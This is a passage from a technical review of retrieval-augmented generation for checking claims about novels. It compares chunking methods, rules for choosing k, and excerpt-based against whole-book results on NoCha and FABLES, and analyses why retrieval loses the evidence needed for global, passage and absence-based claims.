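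How a program chooses excerpt boundaries seems to matter less than one might expect. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on large collections of documents. Some of the methods use a language model to summarise each document or describe each excerpt's context. The methods that required more computation rarely beat plain 512-token excerpts with a 25-token overlap. Adding the document's title to each excerpt required little computation and performed well, but it would not help within a single novel, where all the excerpts would get the same title.

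*Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of dividing texts into excerpts on GutenQA, a set of questions about public-domain books, including novels. With fixed-length excerpts, which took less than a second to make, the top five included a relevant one 87.9% of the time. Grouping sentences by meaning took eleven minutes and reached 92.4%. The excerpts differed in length between methods, so the gain may not come from better boundaries. LumberChunker, a method designed for stories, exceeded the 48-hour limit.

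Some of the recall figures in that study need careful reading because, for questions without an exact answer in the text, Śmigielski and colleagues counted every excerpt of the right document as relevant. This probably explains why fixed-length excerpts score 90.1% for accuracy in the top five on NovelQA, another set of questions about novels, but 0.44% for recall in the top ten. Any excerpt from the right novel counts as a hit, but full recall would require retrieving the entire novel. Even a perfect search could score no higher than the share of the novel's excerpts that ten results can hold, which is close to the share of the book they cover.

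### Rules for setting k

Karpinska and colleagues used the same values of k for every book. This keeps the prompt's length, and so its cost, nearly constant, but the share of the book covered at k = 50 varies almost sevenfold between the shortest and longest books. This variation may not matter much for a claim about a single scene, because such a claim doesn't require more evidence in a longer book. However, a longer book contains more excerpts that could outrank the right one.

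Another option is to retrieve a fixed share of the book. Covering 15% of each NoCha book with 285-word excerpts takes 20 excerpts for the shortest book, 52 for one of average length and about 135 (roughly 50,000 tokens) for the longest. This makes sense if the amount of evidence grows with the length of the book, as it might for a claim about how a character changes over the story, but it is wasteful for a claim about one greeting at the door. A fixed share can also be too small. In the HoloBench results, 10% of the text covered most of the evidence for some questions but very little of it for others.

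Score-based rules choose a different k for each query. Taguchi and colleagues sort the excerpts by similarity to the query, find the largest drop between two neighbouring scores and keep everything above it. If the scores are 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.61 and 0.60, the largest drop comes after the third excerpt. They then add five more excerpts in case the cutoff is too early. They also ignore drops in the bottom tenth of the list, because cutting there would keep nearly the whole text.

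On HoloBench, this rule recalled between 66% and 76% of the relevant text at all four levels, because it kept more text when more was relevant. On HotpotQA, it kept less than 1% of the text and recalled 71% of the evidence, about the same as a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens. But the result depends heavily on the embedding model. With a different one, recall on HotpotQA fell to 5.5%.

*Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest-gap rule stops too early on questions that need several facts. The paper's new rule finds the bend where the curve of scores flattens, then tests nearby cutoffs to see where the remaining scores start to look like noise. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the largest-gap rule recalled 64% of the relevant passages and the new rule recalled 94%. On MuSiQue, a similar dataset, the new rule raised recall from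 71% to 95%, but the share of correct answers fell from 47.6% to 46.7%.

Their test may also favor rules that stop late. Even with the best possible cutoff for each query, only 52% to 54% of the passages kept were relevant, so many relevant passages must have ranked far down the list. In a novel, the evidence may be in just one of 346 excerpts, and a rule that keeps most of the list would come close to full-context prompting.

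No stopping rule can fix a bad ranking. In the made-up Nusis example, the chest scene scored 7.59, the visitor scene 6.23 and the scene with the wooden bench 1.27. If no other excerpt scored between 6.23 and 1.27, the largest-gap rule would stop after the visitor scene. Adding five more excerpts would probably not help, because the scene of Nusis's failure scored zero.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes a program that learns which range of similarity scores to keep. The range has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the program can leave out the highest-ranked excerpts, which could help when the closest matches are distractors. When the researchers had the program select or reject each excerpt separately, it ended up favoring the full text.

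All of these rules depend on the scores reflecting which excerpts matter. Taguchi and colleagues warn that they don't for a query such as "The summary of this book is:", which contains nothing specific to match. The claim that the ghost Clover is benevolent is a milder case. It names her, but many scenes that mention her could score about the same whether or not they show her kindness, so there would be no clear gap in the scores at which to stop adding excerpts.

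## How accuracy rises with k in a test on 67 novels

In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues tested how GPT-4o's accuracy on NoCha changes with the number of excerpts it is given. BM25 ranked the excerpts of all 67 books, and GPT-4o judged each claim in separate runs with the top 5, 25 and 50 excerpts. Pair accuracy was 28.2% at k = 5, 44.1% at k = 25 and 49.7% at k = 50. With the whole book in the prompt, the same model scored 55.8%, the best result in the study.

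At k = 5, GPT-4o called most claims false whether or not they were, so it wasn't guessing, even though its score was close to the 25% that guessing would give. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which would probably score higher in every run. The differences between the runs are more informative than the scores themselves, because GPT-4o answered each time.

### Comparing the same pairs

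The retrieval runs cover all 1,001 pairs of claims, but the whole-book run covers only the 617 about books that fit in GPT-4o's context window. If the other 384 pairs, which are about longer books, are easier or harder than the rest, the 6.1-point gap between 49.7% and 55.8% is misleading.

Karpinska and colleagues also report results by book length, which allows a fairer comparison. The two shortest bands contain 81 and 536 pairs, which together are the 617 pairs that GPT-4o judged with the whole book. The second row of this table combines the correct answers from those two bands.

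| Set of pairs | Pairs | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 50 | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,001 | 28.2% | 44.1% | 49.7% | – |
| Books that fit GPT-4o's window | 617 | 28.2% | 43.6% | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Common set | 354 | 28.9% | 46.5% | 51.0% | 58.2% |
| Below 75,000 tokens | 81 | 29.6% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 59.3% |
| 75,000 to 127,000 | 536 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 55.2% |
| 127,000 to 180,000 | 320 | 26.6% | 41.6% | 48.1% | – |
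| Above 180,000 | 64 | 35.9% | 60.9% | 68.8% | – |

On the same 617 pairs, GPT-4o got 344 right with the whole book and 299 with 50 excerpts. This 7.3-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between the headline figures, and it is almost the same in both length bands.

The paper's own like-for-like comparison uses the common set, the 354 pairs that all six commercial models labelled (one pair is missing from the retrieval runs). The set is small mainly because Google's Gemini models returned a "prohibited content" error for almost half of the claims, probably over copyright. On this set, the whole book leads by 7.2 points. All 354 pairs are among the 617, so this isn't independent confirmation. On the remaining pairs, though, GPT-4o scored 52.5% with the whole book and 45.1% with 50 excerpts, a gap of 7.4 points. A few unusual books are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

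Chance is also unlikely to explain the 7.3-point gap. If the two runs were independent samples of 617 pairs, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, so the gap would be more than two and a half times its standard error. A paired test would be more precise because it counts only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) used a paired test to compare two search methods that scored 55.7% and 56.8% on NovelQA. Only one of the two was right on each of 183 questions, and the test found no reliable difference (p = 0.24). Karpinska and colleagues reported each run's total but not the overlap between runs, so readers can't run a paired test on NoCha from the published figures.

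The NovelQA study also shows why the same model should answer under both methods. Its accuracy of 56.8% with eight excerpts per question falls between the whole-book scores of open-source models and those of commercial ones. NovelQA cautions that this is not a head-to-head comparison, because the books and the answering model differ. *Narrative World Model* (2026), a study of memory systems for fiction writers, controls for the model by having Claude Opus 4.8 answer every question, whichever system supplied the evidence. NoCha does the same with GPT-4o, and limiting the comparison to the 617 pairs keeps the books the same too.

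Comparing models on the same pairs also weakens Karpinska and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o with 50 excerpts beat every model except GPT-4o with the full book. Claude 3 Opus, the second-best whole-book model, scored 49.4%, just below retrieval's 49.7%, but it judged only 937 pairs because the five longest books didn't fit in its context window. On those pairs, Claude got 463 right and retrieval got 453. On the common set, each got 180 right, so it is fairer to call them tied. Retrieval did clearly beat some other whole-book models. For example, GPT-4 Turbo got 248 of the 617 pairs right with the whole book, 51 fewer than GPT-4o got from 50 excerpts.

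### What each added share of the book is worth

Going from 5 to 25 excerpts raised accuracy by 15.9 points and covered another 5.8% of a NoCha book of average length, a gain of about 2.7 points per 1% of the book. Going from 25 to 50 raised accuracy by 5.6 points and covered another 7.2%, a gain of about 0.8 points per 1%. The paper's higher estimate of 17% average coverage at k = 50 lowers both rates in proportion, to about 2.3 and 0.7. With either estimate, an excerpt ranked between 6th and 25th added, on average, about three and a half times as much accuracy as one ranked between 26th and 50th.

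Beyond k = 50, accuracy rises even more slowly per percentage point of text added. On the 617 pairs, going from 50 excerpts to the full text added between 61 and 86 percentage points of the book, depending on its length, and raised accuracy by 7.3 points, or roughly 0.1 point per percentage point of text. The total gain was still larger than that from doubling k, since the full text added 45 correct answers while going from 25 to 50 excerpts added 30.

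Going from 50 excerpts to the whole book gives the model the missing text, but it also puts the scenes in their original order instead of by rank. The 7.3-point difference may come partly from the order.

The experiment also didn't test k above 50, although 50 excerpts take up only about 18,000 tokens, or a seventh of GPT-4o's window, which left room for 100 or 200. Accuracy was still rising at k = 50. With more excerpts, it might have approached the whole-book score, levelled off below it or even passed it before distractors began to outweigh the added evidence. Karpinska and colleagues think retrieval probably has an upper limit on NoCha because it struggles with global claims. That is plausible, but results at three values of k can't show where the limit is.

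A later test suggests that whether accuracy rises with k depends on which model reads the excerpts. Li and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to retrieve 3, 5 and 10 excerpts for the 63 pairs about NoCha's four classic books, the only public part of the dataset. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, scored 33.3%, 38.1% and 41.3%. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 17.5%, 11.1% and 15.9%, all below chance and with no upward trend. In the BM25 experiment, GPT-4o scored 33.3%, 44.4% and 52.4% on the same 63 pairs at k = 5, 25 and 50.

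Li and colleagues also trained the smaller model on questions and claims about stories, gave it a summary of the book and used their own embedding model to choose the excerpts. It then scored 55.6%, 49.2% and 54.0%. These changes helped far more than any increase in k in their study, though with 63 pairs, a difference of six points is only four pairs. Of the NoCha books, the models are also most likely to have seen the classics in training, so new novels could give different results.

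### Sentence, passage and global claims

Accuracy differs greatly between kinds of claims, which the average doesn't show. Karpinska and colleagues broke down the results for the 121 pairs with a recorded evidence scope.

| Evidence scope | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 50 | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 46.7% (7 of 15) | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 61.5% (8 of 13) |
| Passage | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 43.8% (21 of 48) | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 64.7% (22 of 34) |
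| Global | 25.9% (15 of 58) | 29.3% (17 of 58) | 41.4% (24 of 58) | 47.7% (21 of 44) |

Accuracy is highest on sentence claims at every k, as expected, because a single well-ranked excerpt can be enough to judge such a claim. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o scored higher on these claims than with the whole book. Having less irrelevant text may have helped, since the model also did better on short-story collections when it was given only the relevant story.

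Accuracy on passage and global claims improves at different values of k. Going from 5 to 25 excerpts added ten correct passage pairs but only two global ones, while going from 25 to 50 added one passage pair and seven global ones. This is consistent with global claims needing several pieces of evidence. If a claim depends on five scenes, retrieving only three may not help the model judge it, so accuracy can stay flat until the last scenes are retrieved.

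The largest gap between the two methods is on passage-level claims, where using the whole book beats using 50 excerpts by 19 points. The lead is only 6 points on global claims, even though retrieval's main weakness is supposed to be evidence scattered through the book, because GPT-4o got fewer than half of the global pairs right even with the full text. That left less accuracy to lose by switching to excerpts. GPT-4o handled passage-level claims well when it had the full text.

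The way the pipeline splits the book may explain part of the passage gap. Evidence that runs over several paragraphs often falls into two excerpts, and BM25 may rank only one of them high enough to be retrieved. If so, retrieving the neighbours of each high-ranking excerpt would help passage claims more than raising k, but Karpinska and colleagues didn't test this.

All of these figures come from tiny samples. For sentence claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 89% at k = 50 and from 36% to 82% with the whole book, so the apparent advantage of retrieval could easily be noise. The intervals for passage claims also overlap, at 33% to 60% with excerpts and 48% to 79% with the whole book.

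The two methods were also scored on different sets of pairs. With the whole book, GPT-4o could judge only 91 of the 121 pairs, leaving out 2 sentence, 14 passage and 14 global pairs about longer books. The missing passage pairs matter most. If retrieval got all 14 wrong, its 22 correct answers are all among the 34 shared pairs, and the two methods tie. If it got all 14 right, only 8 of its correct answers are among the shared pairs, and the whole book leads by 41 points. The true gap is between 0 and 41 points. Retrieval leads on the shared sentence claims, because even if both missing pairs were among its 11 correct answers, it got 9 of the 13 shared pairs right, one more than GPT-4o did with the whole book.

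Results from Claude 3 Opus provide a rough check, because all 121 pairs fit in its context window. Given the whole book, it scored 53.3% on sentence claims, 58.3% on passage claims and 44.8% on global claims. It was 20 points behind GPT-4o with 50 excerpts on sentence claims, but 12.5 points ahead on passage claims and 3 points ahead on global claims. This is the same pattern as with GPT-4o alone, now on matching pairs, although the gaps may partly reflect differences between the two models.

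### The odd result for the longest books

Retrieval was most accurate on the longest books, where the excerpts covered the smallest share of the text. At k = 50, GPT-4o got 44 of the 64 pairs about books above 180,000 tokens right (68.8%), compared with 48% to 52% in the other length bands. Fifty excerpts cover between 5.5% and 7.8% of these long books, but between 24% and 38% of books below 75,000 tokens. Accuracy was also highest on the long books at k = 5 and k = 25.

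Karpinska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between a book's length and accuracy at k = 50 (p = 0.03). At k = 5 and 25, the correlations are weaker and not significant. Accuracy is slightly lower in the two middle length bands than in the shortest, then rises sharply in the longest, so the longest books probably account for most of the correlation.

The 64 pairs come from only five books. *Little Women*, *House of Flame and Shadow* and *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride* have 15 pairs each, *The Book of Love* has 10 and *Fourth Wing* has 9. Pairs about the same book aren't independent, because they share its style and often its annotator, and one annotator may write easier claims than another. A score as high as 68.8% would be hard to attribute to luck with 64 independent pairs, but this result is closer to five observations.

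Memorization is another possible explanation. *Little Women* was almost certainly in GPT-4o's training data, so a few excerpts might be enough for the model to recall the plot. But that book can't account for the whole effect, because even if the model got all 15 *Little Women* pairs right, it must have got 29 of the other 49 right, which is 59%. *Fourth Wing* came out in May 2023 and may also have been in the training data. *House of Flame and Shadow* and *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride* are later volumes of series, and the training data may have included the earlier books. Annotators were told to write claims that only a reader of the particular volume could judge, which limits that advantage.

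Other evidence that models answer from memory is weak. At k = 50, GPT-4o scored 52.4% on the classics, 47.2% on books from 2023 and 51.9% on books from 2024, so it did not score consistently higher on the books it was more likely to have seen. *CLIPPER* (2025), which tests claim verification on 479 public-domain works of fiction, found that possible exposure to the books in training made no difference to the scores of its baseline models. Neither finding rules out an effect for a few very popular novels.

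Results from the Gemini models, which could fit the long books in their context windows, give little support to the idea that the claims about these books were easier. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 14 of 30 such pairs right (46.7%), close to its overall score of 48.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on them than it did overall. However, those 30 pairs are fewer than half of the 64 and may not include the ones that were easy for retrieval. Genre doesn't explain the result either. At least three of the five books are fantasy, and retrieval at k = 50 was least accurate on speculative fiction (45.9%, against 50.8% for contemporary and 56.7% for historical fiction).

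The remaining possibility is that long books suit BM25. A longer novel has more room to repeat its important facts, which gives the search more chances to find each one. It also has more excerpts to choose from, so the top 50 of about 900 in the longest book can all be fairly close matches to the claim, while the top 50 of about 133 in the shortest will include many that barely relate to it. If this is right, the number of good matches matters more than coverage. Testing this would require knowing where the evidence is, which NoCha doesn't record.

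None of the five books fit whole in GPT-4o's context window, so these results don't show that retrieval beats full-context prompting on very long novels. GPT-4o might have scored even higher with the full text.

### Missing scenes or scrambled order

Karpinska and colleagues attribute retrieval's weak results on global claims to the order of the excerpts. This explanation is reasonable, because a claim may depend on whether a character made a promise before or after a betrayal, and sorting excerpts by BM25 score doesn't preserve that sequence. But every retrieval run used ranked order, so they didn't test the explanation.

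Missing evidence seems to be at least part of the problem. Correct answers on global pairs rose from 17 of 58 at k = 25 to 24 of 58 at k = 50, although the larger set of excerpts was just as scrambled. If order were the only problem, adding more excerpts out of sequence should have helped little. GPT-4o also failed on 23 of 44 global pairs when it had the complete text in the right order, so many of these claims were too hard for it however the evidence was presented.

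Giving the model the same 50 excerpts in both orders would distinguish between the two explanations. This test is worth running because *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found that a simple method, which keeps excerpts in document order, matched or beat more complicated ones on several other benchmarks.

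## Where retrieval loses the evidence for a judgement

A search can work as designed and still leave out evidence a reader needs to judge a claim. Some losses come from the ranking, and a better ranking would recover them. For example, BM25 can miss a scene that shares no words with the claim. Other losses occur because no single excerpt, and sometimes no small set of excerpts, contains the evidence for the claim.

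### Evidence in several scenes, or between the lines

One false claim in NoCha, about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, is that Sonya befriends Trey's sister Anna, a potter, and his cousin Owen Poole, who helps investigate the mystery of the lost brides. The only error is that Owen is Sonya's cousin, not Trey's. A search should easily find passages about Anna, her pottery and the mystery, which support the rest of the claim. But the scene that explains the family tree may mention none of these, so the search could miss it.

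Many false claims take more than one passage to refute. FABLES is Kim and colleagues' dataset of claims from model-written book summaries. They sorted 205 of its false claims by the reasoning needed to refute them. Direct evidence was enough for 36.8%, while half needed indirect reasoning, meaning several steps or an argument that nothing in the book supports the claim. One summary, for example, says that Alex and Jack, two characters in Emma Cline's *The Guest*, bond over their shared experiences. The reader who rejected this claim reasoned that Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home and that Alex plainly doesn't live that way. A model would need passages about both characters' lives, and neither passage has to mention the other character.

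Retrieval can miss implied evidence even when it is close to the scene that the search finds. In *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher named Wyatt apologises to Ernest, the narrator, who doesn't know why. The following pages strongly imply that Wyatt is sorry about a bad review, which he believes his author McTavish wrote. An excerpt that ends with the apology omits the reason for it. Adding the neighbouring excerpts would probably fix this case but wouldn't help with Owen's family tree.

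### Passages that later scenes overturn

An excerpt can also support a claim that the rest of the book contradicts. Another claim about the train mystery is that none of the writers on board went on an excursion to a gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. This is false, because Juliet, who is also an accomplished writer, went along. The reader later learns that the festival had originally invited her too. But one passage seems to confirm the claim, as the ordinary tourists leave on the trip while rows of chairs stand ready for the festival audience. Karpinska and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus labelled the claim true because of this passage, even though the model had the whole book. A model with only that excerpt would have had little reason to answer differently.

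Dialogue causes a similar problem because characters lie. In *Safe and Sound*, Tyson says a woman wanted people to think she couldn't have survived. He is lying, which is clear from the full story but may not be clear from the excerpt alone. GPT-4o cited this lie as evidence even though it had the full text.

Knowing the later scenes can mislead a model too. Ernest's agent, not McTavish, turns out to have been behind the bad review. GPT-4o, again given the whole book, used this to reject the claim that Wyatt apologised because he believed McTavish had written the review. The claim is true because Wyatt did believe this when he apologised.

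In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a checker for model-written answers. It splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o mini compare each claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences. The model then rereads the full context and can revise its verdict, for instance when one window supports a claim but other text overrides it. On 408 answers, this second reading raised the share of flawed answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8%, with almost no loss of precision. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, the second reading helped the checker catch more flawed answers but also raised more false alarms, and the combined score stayed the same.

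These results are only weak evidence about novels. The contexts were short, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed because of an overriding passage. Individual cases in NoCha show that a single excerpt can mislead a model about a novel, but how often this happens is unknown.

### Claims that only absence can refute

A summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* states that Patricia Liu discovers that June has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts June. The reader who checked the summary wrote that Patricia never confronts June. No passage in the book states that the confrontation did not happen, so a search has nothing to retrieve. Of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, readers rejected 19.4% for lack of support in the book and supplied no quotation for 7.7%.

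A failed search is some evidence that an event never happens, but its strength depends on how reliable the search is. Suppose half of the claims being checked describe a scene that is in the book, and the search finds such scenes 70% of the time. If the search doesn't find the scene, there is still a 23% chance that it exists (0.15 / 0.65). If the search succeeds 95% of the time, the chance is about 5%. The model has no information about the search's reliability. It also never receives an empty result, because the pipeline always returns k excerpts. For the *Yellowface* claim, these would probably show Patricia and June in other scenes.

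Conversely, one excerpt can refute a claim that something never happens, such as the one about the writers and the gorge, but confirming the claim requires the whole book.

### Counts and complete lists

To answer a question that asks for a total, a model must see every instance. Karpinska and colleagues quote an example from NovelQA: "How many times has Bran jumped off and ran?" If each excerpt contains one jump, a model with five excerpts can count no more than five. If retrieval misses a jump, the count will be too low, and nothing in the retrieved excerpts will show this.

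In *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such questions with GlobalQA, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions about counts, rankings and extremes in a set of about 2,000 résumés. The search returned 20 résumés per question, but 42.6% of the questions require more than 20, and some require 50. A standard retrieval pipeline scored 1.51 out of 100 for its answers. The same kind of pipeline scored 16.6 on HotpotQA, whose questions need only a few documents.

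The main problem was the search itself rather than the limit of 20. It scored about 8 out of 100 for finding the right résumés, which means one or two correct results among the 20 for a question with exactly 20 relevant ones. Luo and colleagues' own system filters out irrelevant résumés and leaves the counting and sorting to ordinary program code. With the largest model they tried, it reached 6.63 overall but only 0.01 on counting questions. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a language model helped decide which résumés were relevant, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. The benchmark shows that a fixed k suits such questions badly, but its scores don't carry over to novels or to current models.

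In *Recall Them All*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for complete lists of characters' friends, opponents, relatives and so on in ten books and series, nearly all of them fiction. Harry Potter, for example, has 57 friends. The model listed at most about half of the correct names from memory. When it also received the top 20 passages for each query, a few at a time, it found nearly 80%.

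Singhania and colleagues also read samples of the retrieved passages and estimated that a careful person could identify about 90% of all the names from them. By that estimate, the search failed to retrieve enough evidence for about a tenth of the names, and the model missed roughly another tenth.

The lists also contained many wrong names. After a first round of pruning, only about 10% of the names were correct. Pruning until at least half were correct lowered recall to 48%, and pruning with a target of 80% correct lowered it to about 30%. One version of the system listed 140 opponents for Stannis Baratheon of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, who has 60.

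The system was most likely to miss rarely mentioned characters. For the four relations with the longest lists, it found 91% of the frequently mentioned characters but only 65% to 68% of the others. Opponents were harder to find than friends. Novels tend to use recognisable words for friends, such as "companion" or "mate", but often show enmity only through hostile conversations.

Recall would probably be lower for a new novel, because most of the books in the test are widely discussed online and GPT-3.5 sometimes supplied names that weren't in the passages. A later version of the study, *Recall Them All* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2025), again reports higher recall than either memory alone or standard RAG.

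### Theme and style

Claims about theme or style can have too much evidence to cite in a few passages. One of the FABLES readers felt that 20 or 30 quotations would fit some broader claims. Another could tell at once whether a claim such as "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but struggled to find a passage that proved it, because the theme was mostly implicit. A third pointed out that the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. Direct evidence refuted 46.5% of the false claims about events, but only 16.7% of those about themes, setting or narrative form.

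Excerpts could still be enough to check some of these claims. A few random pages usually show whether a novel has a first-person narrator. But BM25 selects excerpts by matching words in the claim, not at random. For a claim that the narrative "is non-linear and features flashbacks", it ranks excerpts containing those words higher, though a novelist who writes flashbacks has little reason to use them. Even well-chosen excerpts wouldn't show whether the story is linear unless the model was also told where each one came in the book.

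### What GPT-4o answers when the evidence is missing

In NoCha, GPT-4o often misjudged true claims when evidence was missing. It labelled only 33.7% of them correctly with five excerpts, compared with 77.5% with the whole book. For false claims, the figures were 90.0% with five excerpts and 75.9% with the whole book.

| Text given to GPT-4o | True claims correct | False claims correct | Both correct | FALSE for both | TRUE for both | Both wrong |
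|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 33.7% | 90.0% | 28.2% | 61.8% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| k = 25 | 57.5% | 81.7% | 44.1% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| k = 50 | 65.7% | 79.6% | 49.7% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| Whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% | 20.1% | 21.7% | 2.4% |

The first three columns of percentages come from Karpinska and colleagues. The last three follow from their counts by subtraction, assuming every answer was TRUE or FALSE. The whole-book row covers only the 617 pairs that fit in GPT-4o's context window.

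Each of the 1,001 pairs contains one true claim and one false claim. At k = 5, GPT-4o labelled 901 of the false claims correctly, but it also labelled the true claim correctly in only 282 of those pairs. In the other 619, it answered FALSE to both claims. For most of these, it probably had no evidence against the false claim and would have rejected any claim on the subject. Five excerpts therefore look better than the whole book on false claims alone, but not on pair accuracy, which requires both answers to be correct.

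As k rises, these double rejections become less common, as expected if missing evidence causes them. The opposite error, accepting both claims, becomes more common. The two claims in a pair share most of their details, so a longer text may contain enough support to make both look right. With the whole book, the two errors are about equally frequent.

A model can favour FALSE even when it has all the evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the whole book, labelled 83.5% of false claims correctly but only 55.3% of true ones. GPT-4o is a better test of the effect of missing evidence because its answers were balanced when it had the full text.

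The wording of the prompt probably contributes. The prompt says three times that the judgement should be "based on the excerpts provided". Since TRUE requires the whole statement to be true on that basis, a single unconfirmed detail makes the answer FALSE. The same rule does less harm when the model has the whole book, because an event that a novel never mentions is reasonable to doubt. Five excerpts leave out nearly everything in the book, so an event's absence from them is little reason to doubt it.

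Karpinska and colleagues didn't test other wordings of the retrieval prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown. The FABLES prompt has no rule about parts of a statement, and models only had to judge whether the statement was true or false based on the context. They also rejected too many claims when they had little text, so that rule can't be the whole explanation.

### Quotations, excerpts and whole books in FABLES

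FABLES compares more kinds of evidence than NoCha. Five language models summarised 26 recent books, nearly all novels, and Kim and colleagues hired 14 readers who already knew the books to check 3,158 claims from the summaries. The readers labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and copied out quotations as evidence where they could.

Kim and colleagues tested models as judges on seven novels shorter than 125,000 tokens, using only the claims that readers had labelled faithful (654) or unfaithful (69). GPT-4 Turbo judged these 723 claims under four conditions: no evidence, the readers' quotations, five BM25 excerpts and the entire book. Claude 3 Opus judged them only with the entire book.

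The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of rejected claims that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the model rejects. Kim and colleagues report full counts only for the whole-book runs. The table's counts for the other runs are approximate, calculated from the two F1 scores and the totals.

| Model and evidence | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Unfaithful claims rejected (of 69) | Faithful claims rejected (of 654) |
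|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, none | 0.305 | 0.167 | about 55 | about 534 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 | about 57 | about 315 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five BM25 excerpts | 0.779 | 0.249 | about 41 | about 219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, entire book | 0.932 | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus, entire book | 0.955 | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |

With no evidence, GPT-4 Turbo rejected about four claims in five. This is the same tendency as in NoCha, and it weakens as the model gets more text. Rejecting every claim would give an F1 of 0.174 on unfaithful claims, so the 0.249 with BM25 is only a modest improvement. With five excerpts, about 84% of the claims that GPT-4 Turbo rejected were faithful.

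With the entire book, this F1 rose to 0.386 because GPT-4 Turbo rejected far fewer faithful claims, although it also found about 13 fewer errors than with BM25. Kim and colleagues' recall figures for individual books show the same pattern. For Catherine Chidgey's *Pet*, switching from BM25 to the entire book lowered the share of unfaithful claims rejected from 65% to 26% and raised the share of faithful claims accepted from 60% to 92%. With this model, someone who wants to catch as many errors as possible and can recheck every rejected claim by hand might therefore prefer BM25's excerpts.

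Claude 3 Opus did much better, but not well enough to replace a human reader. It missed 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims, and 31 of the 72 claims it rejected were faithful. Three-quarters of the claims it missed needed indirect reasoning, compared with 63% of all unfaithful claims in the seven books. The F1 scores on faithful claims are high mainly because most claims are faithful. Accepting every claim would score 0.950, about the same as Claude's 0.955 and higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.932.

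Kim and colleagues conclude that checking claims against retrieved passages "completely fails" on this task. That is fair for GPT-4 Turbo given five short excerpts, but they didn't test a larger k or run Claude with excerpts. The sample is also small, with only 69 unfaithful claims. The human labels are not perfect either. A second reader checked 115 claims from two of the books and agreed with the original labels 91.3% of the time.

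### Why the readers' quotations did no better than BM25

The quotations scored about the same as BM25 on unfaithful claims (0.259 against 0.249) and clearly worse on faithful ones (0.675 against 0.779), even though people who knew the books had picked the quotations for those claims.

Over all 26 books, the quotations averaged 244 tokens for claims that GPT-4 Turbo accepted and 149 for those it rejected, compared with more than 1,100 tokens of BM25 excerpts in both cases. The quotations were also hard to understand out of context. The claims use full names, because GPT-4 had rewritten them to stand alone, while the quotations often contain only pronouns. A model given two lines of dialogue may not be able to tell who "she" is, even if that is clear to someone who has read the book.

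In Kim and colleagues' analysis of unfaithful claims, readers' quotations covered every part of their reasoning only 56% of the time. Where evidence was missing, the reader had often found nothing relevant in the book, as happens when the only sign that a claim is false is that the book never mentions what it describes.

The F1 scores understate how useful the quotations were. With quotations, GPT-4 Turbo rejected about 83% of unfaithful claims and 48% of faithful ones, a difference of 35 points. With BM25, it rejected 59% and 33%, a difference of 26 points. The quotations helped the model distinguish unfaithful claims from faithful ones, but they also made it reject more of both. Fewer than one claim in ten was unfaithful, so these extra rejections greatly reduced precision.

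A search could therefore achieve 100% evidence recall by returning exactly the sentences a reader would quote, yet leave the model without the names and situation it needs to interpret them. BM25's excerpts were less precisely chosen but included more of the surrounding text.

Singhania and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to prune their lists of characters. They gave GPT-3.5 two supporting passages for each name and asked whether the relationship was correct. The model rejected so many correct names that recall fell from 78% to 50%.

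### An "insufficient evidence" answer

If models tend to answer FALSE because evidence is missing, letting them answer that a claim can't be verified seems an obvious remedy. The FABLES readers had this option and used it for only 71 of the 3,158 claims (2.2%), but they had read the whole book. A model with five excerpts would have good reason to use it far more often. Kim and colleagues left the claims that readers couldn't verify out of their experiment and asked the models only for true or false.

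Yu and colleagues' checker has a third label, which separates claims that the context contradicts from claims that have no basis in it. In their example, an answer about a free trial states that verified new users can get one seven-day extension. Three sentences of the policy together support this, but no window contains all three, so the checker at first finds no basis for the claim. It corrects the verdict after the model reads the full text. A model that has seen only part of a text can't establish that the whole text contains no evidence for a claim. On the larger of their two benchmarks, rechecking against the full text raised the F1 score for detecting baseless claims by 0.205.

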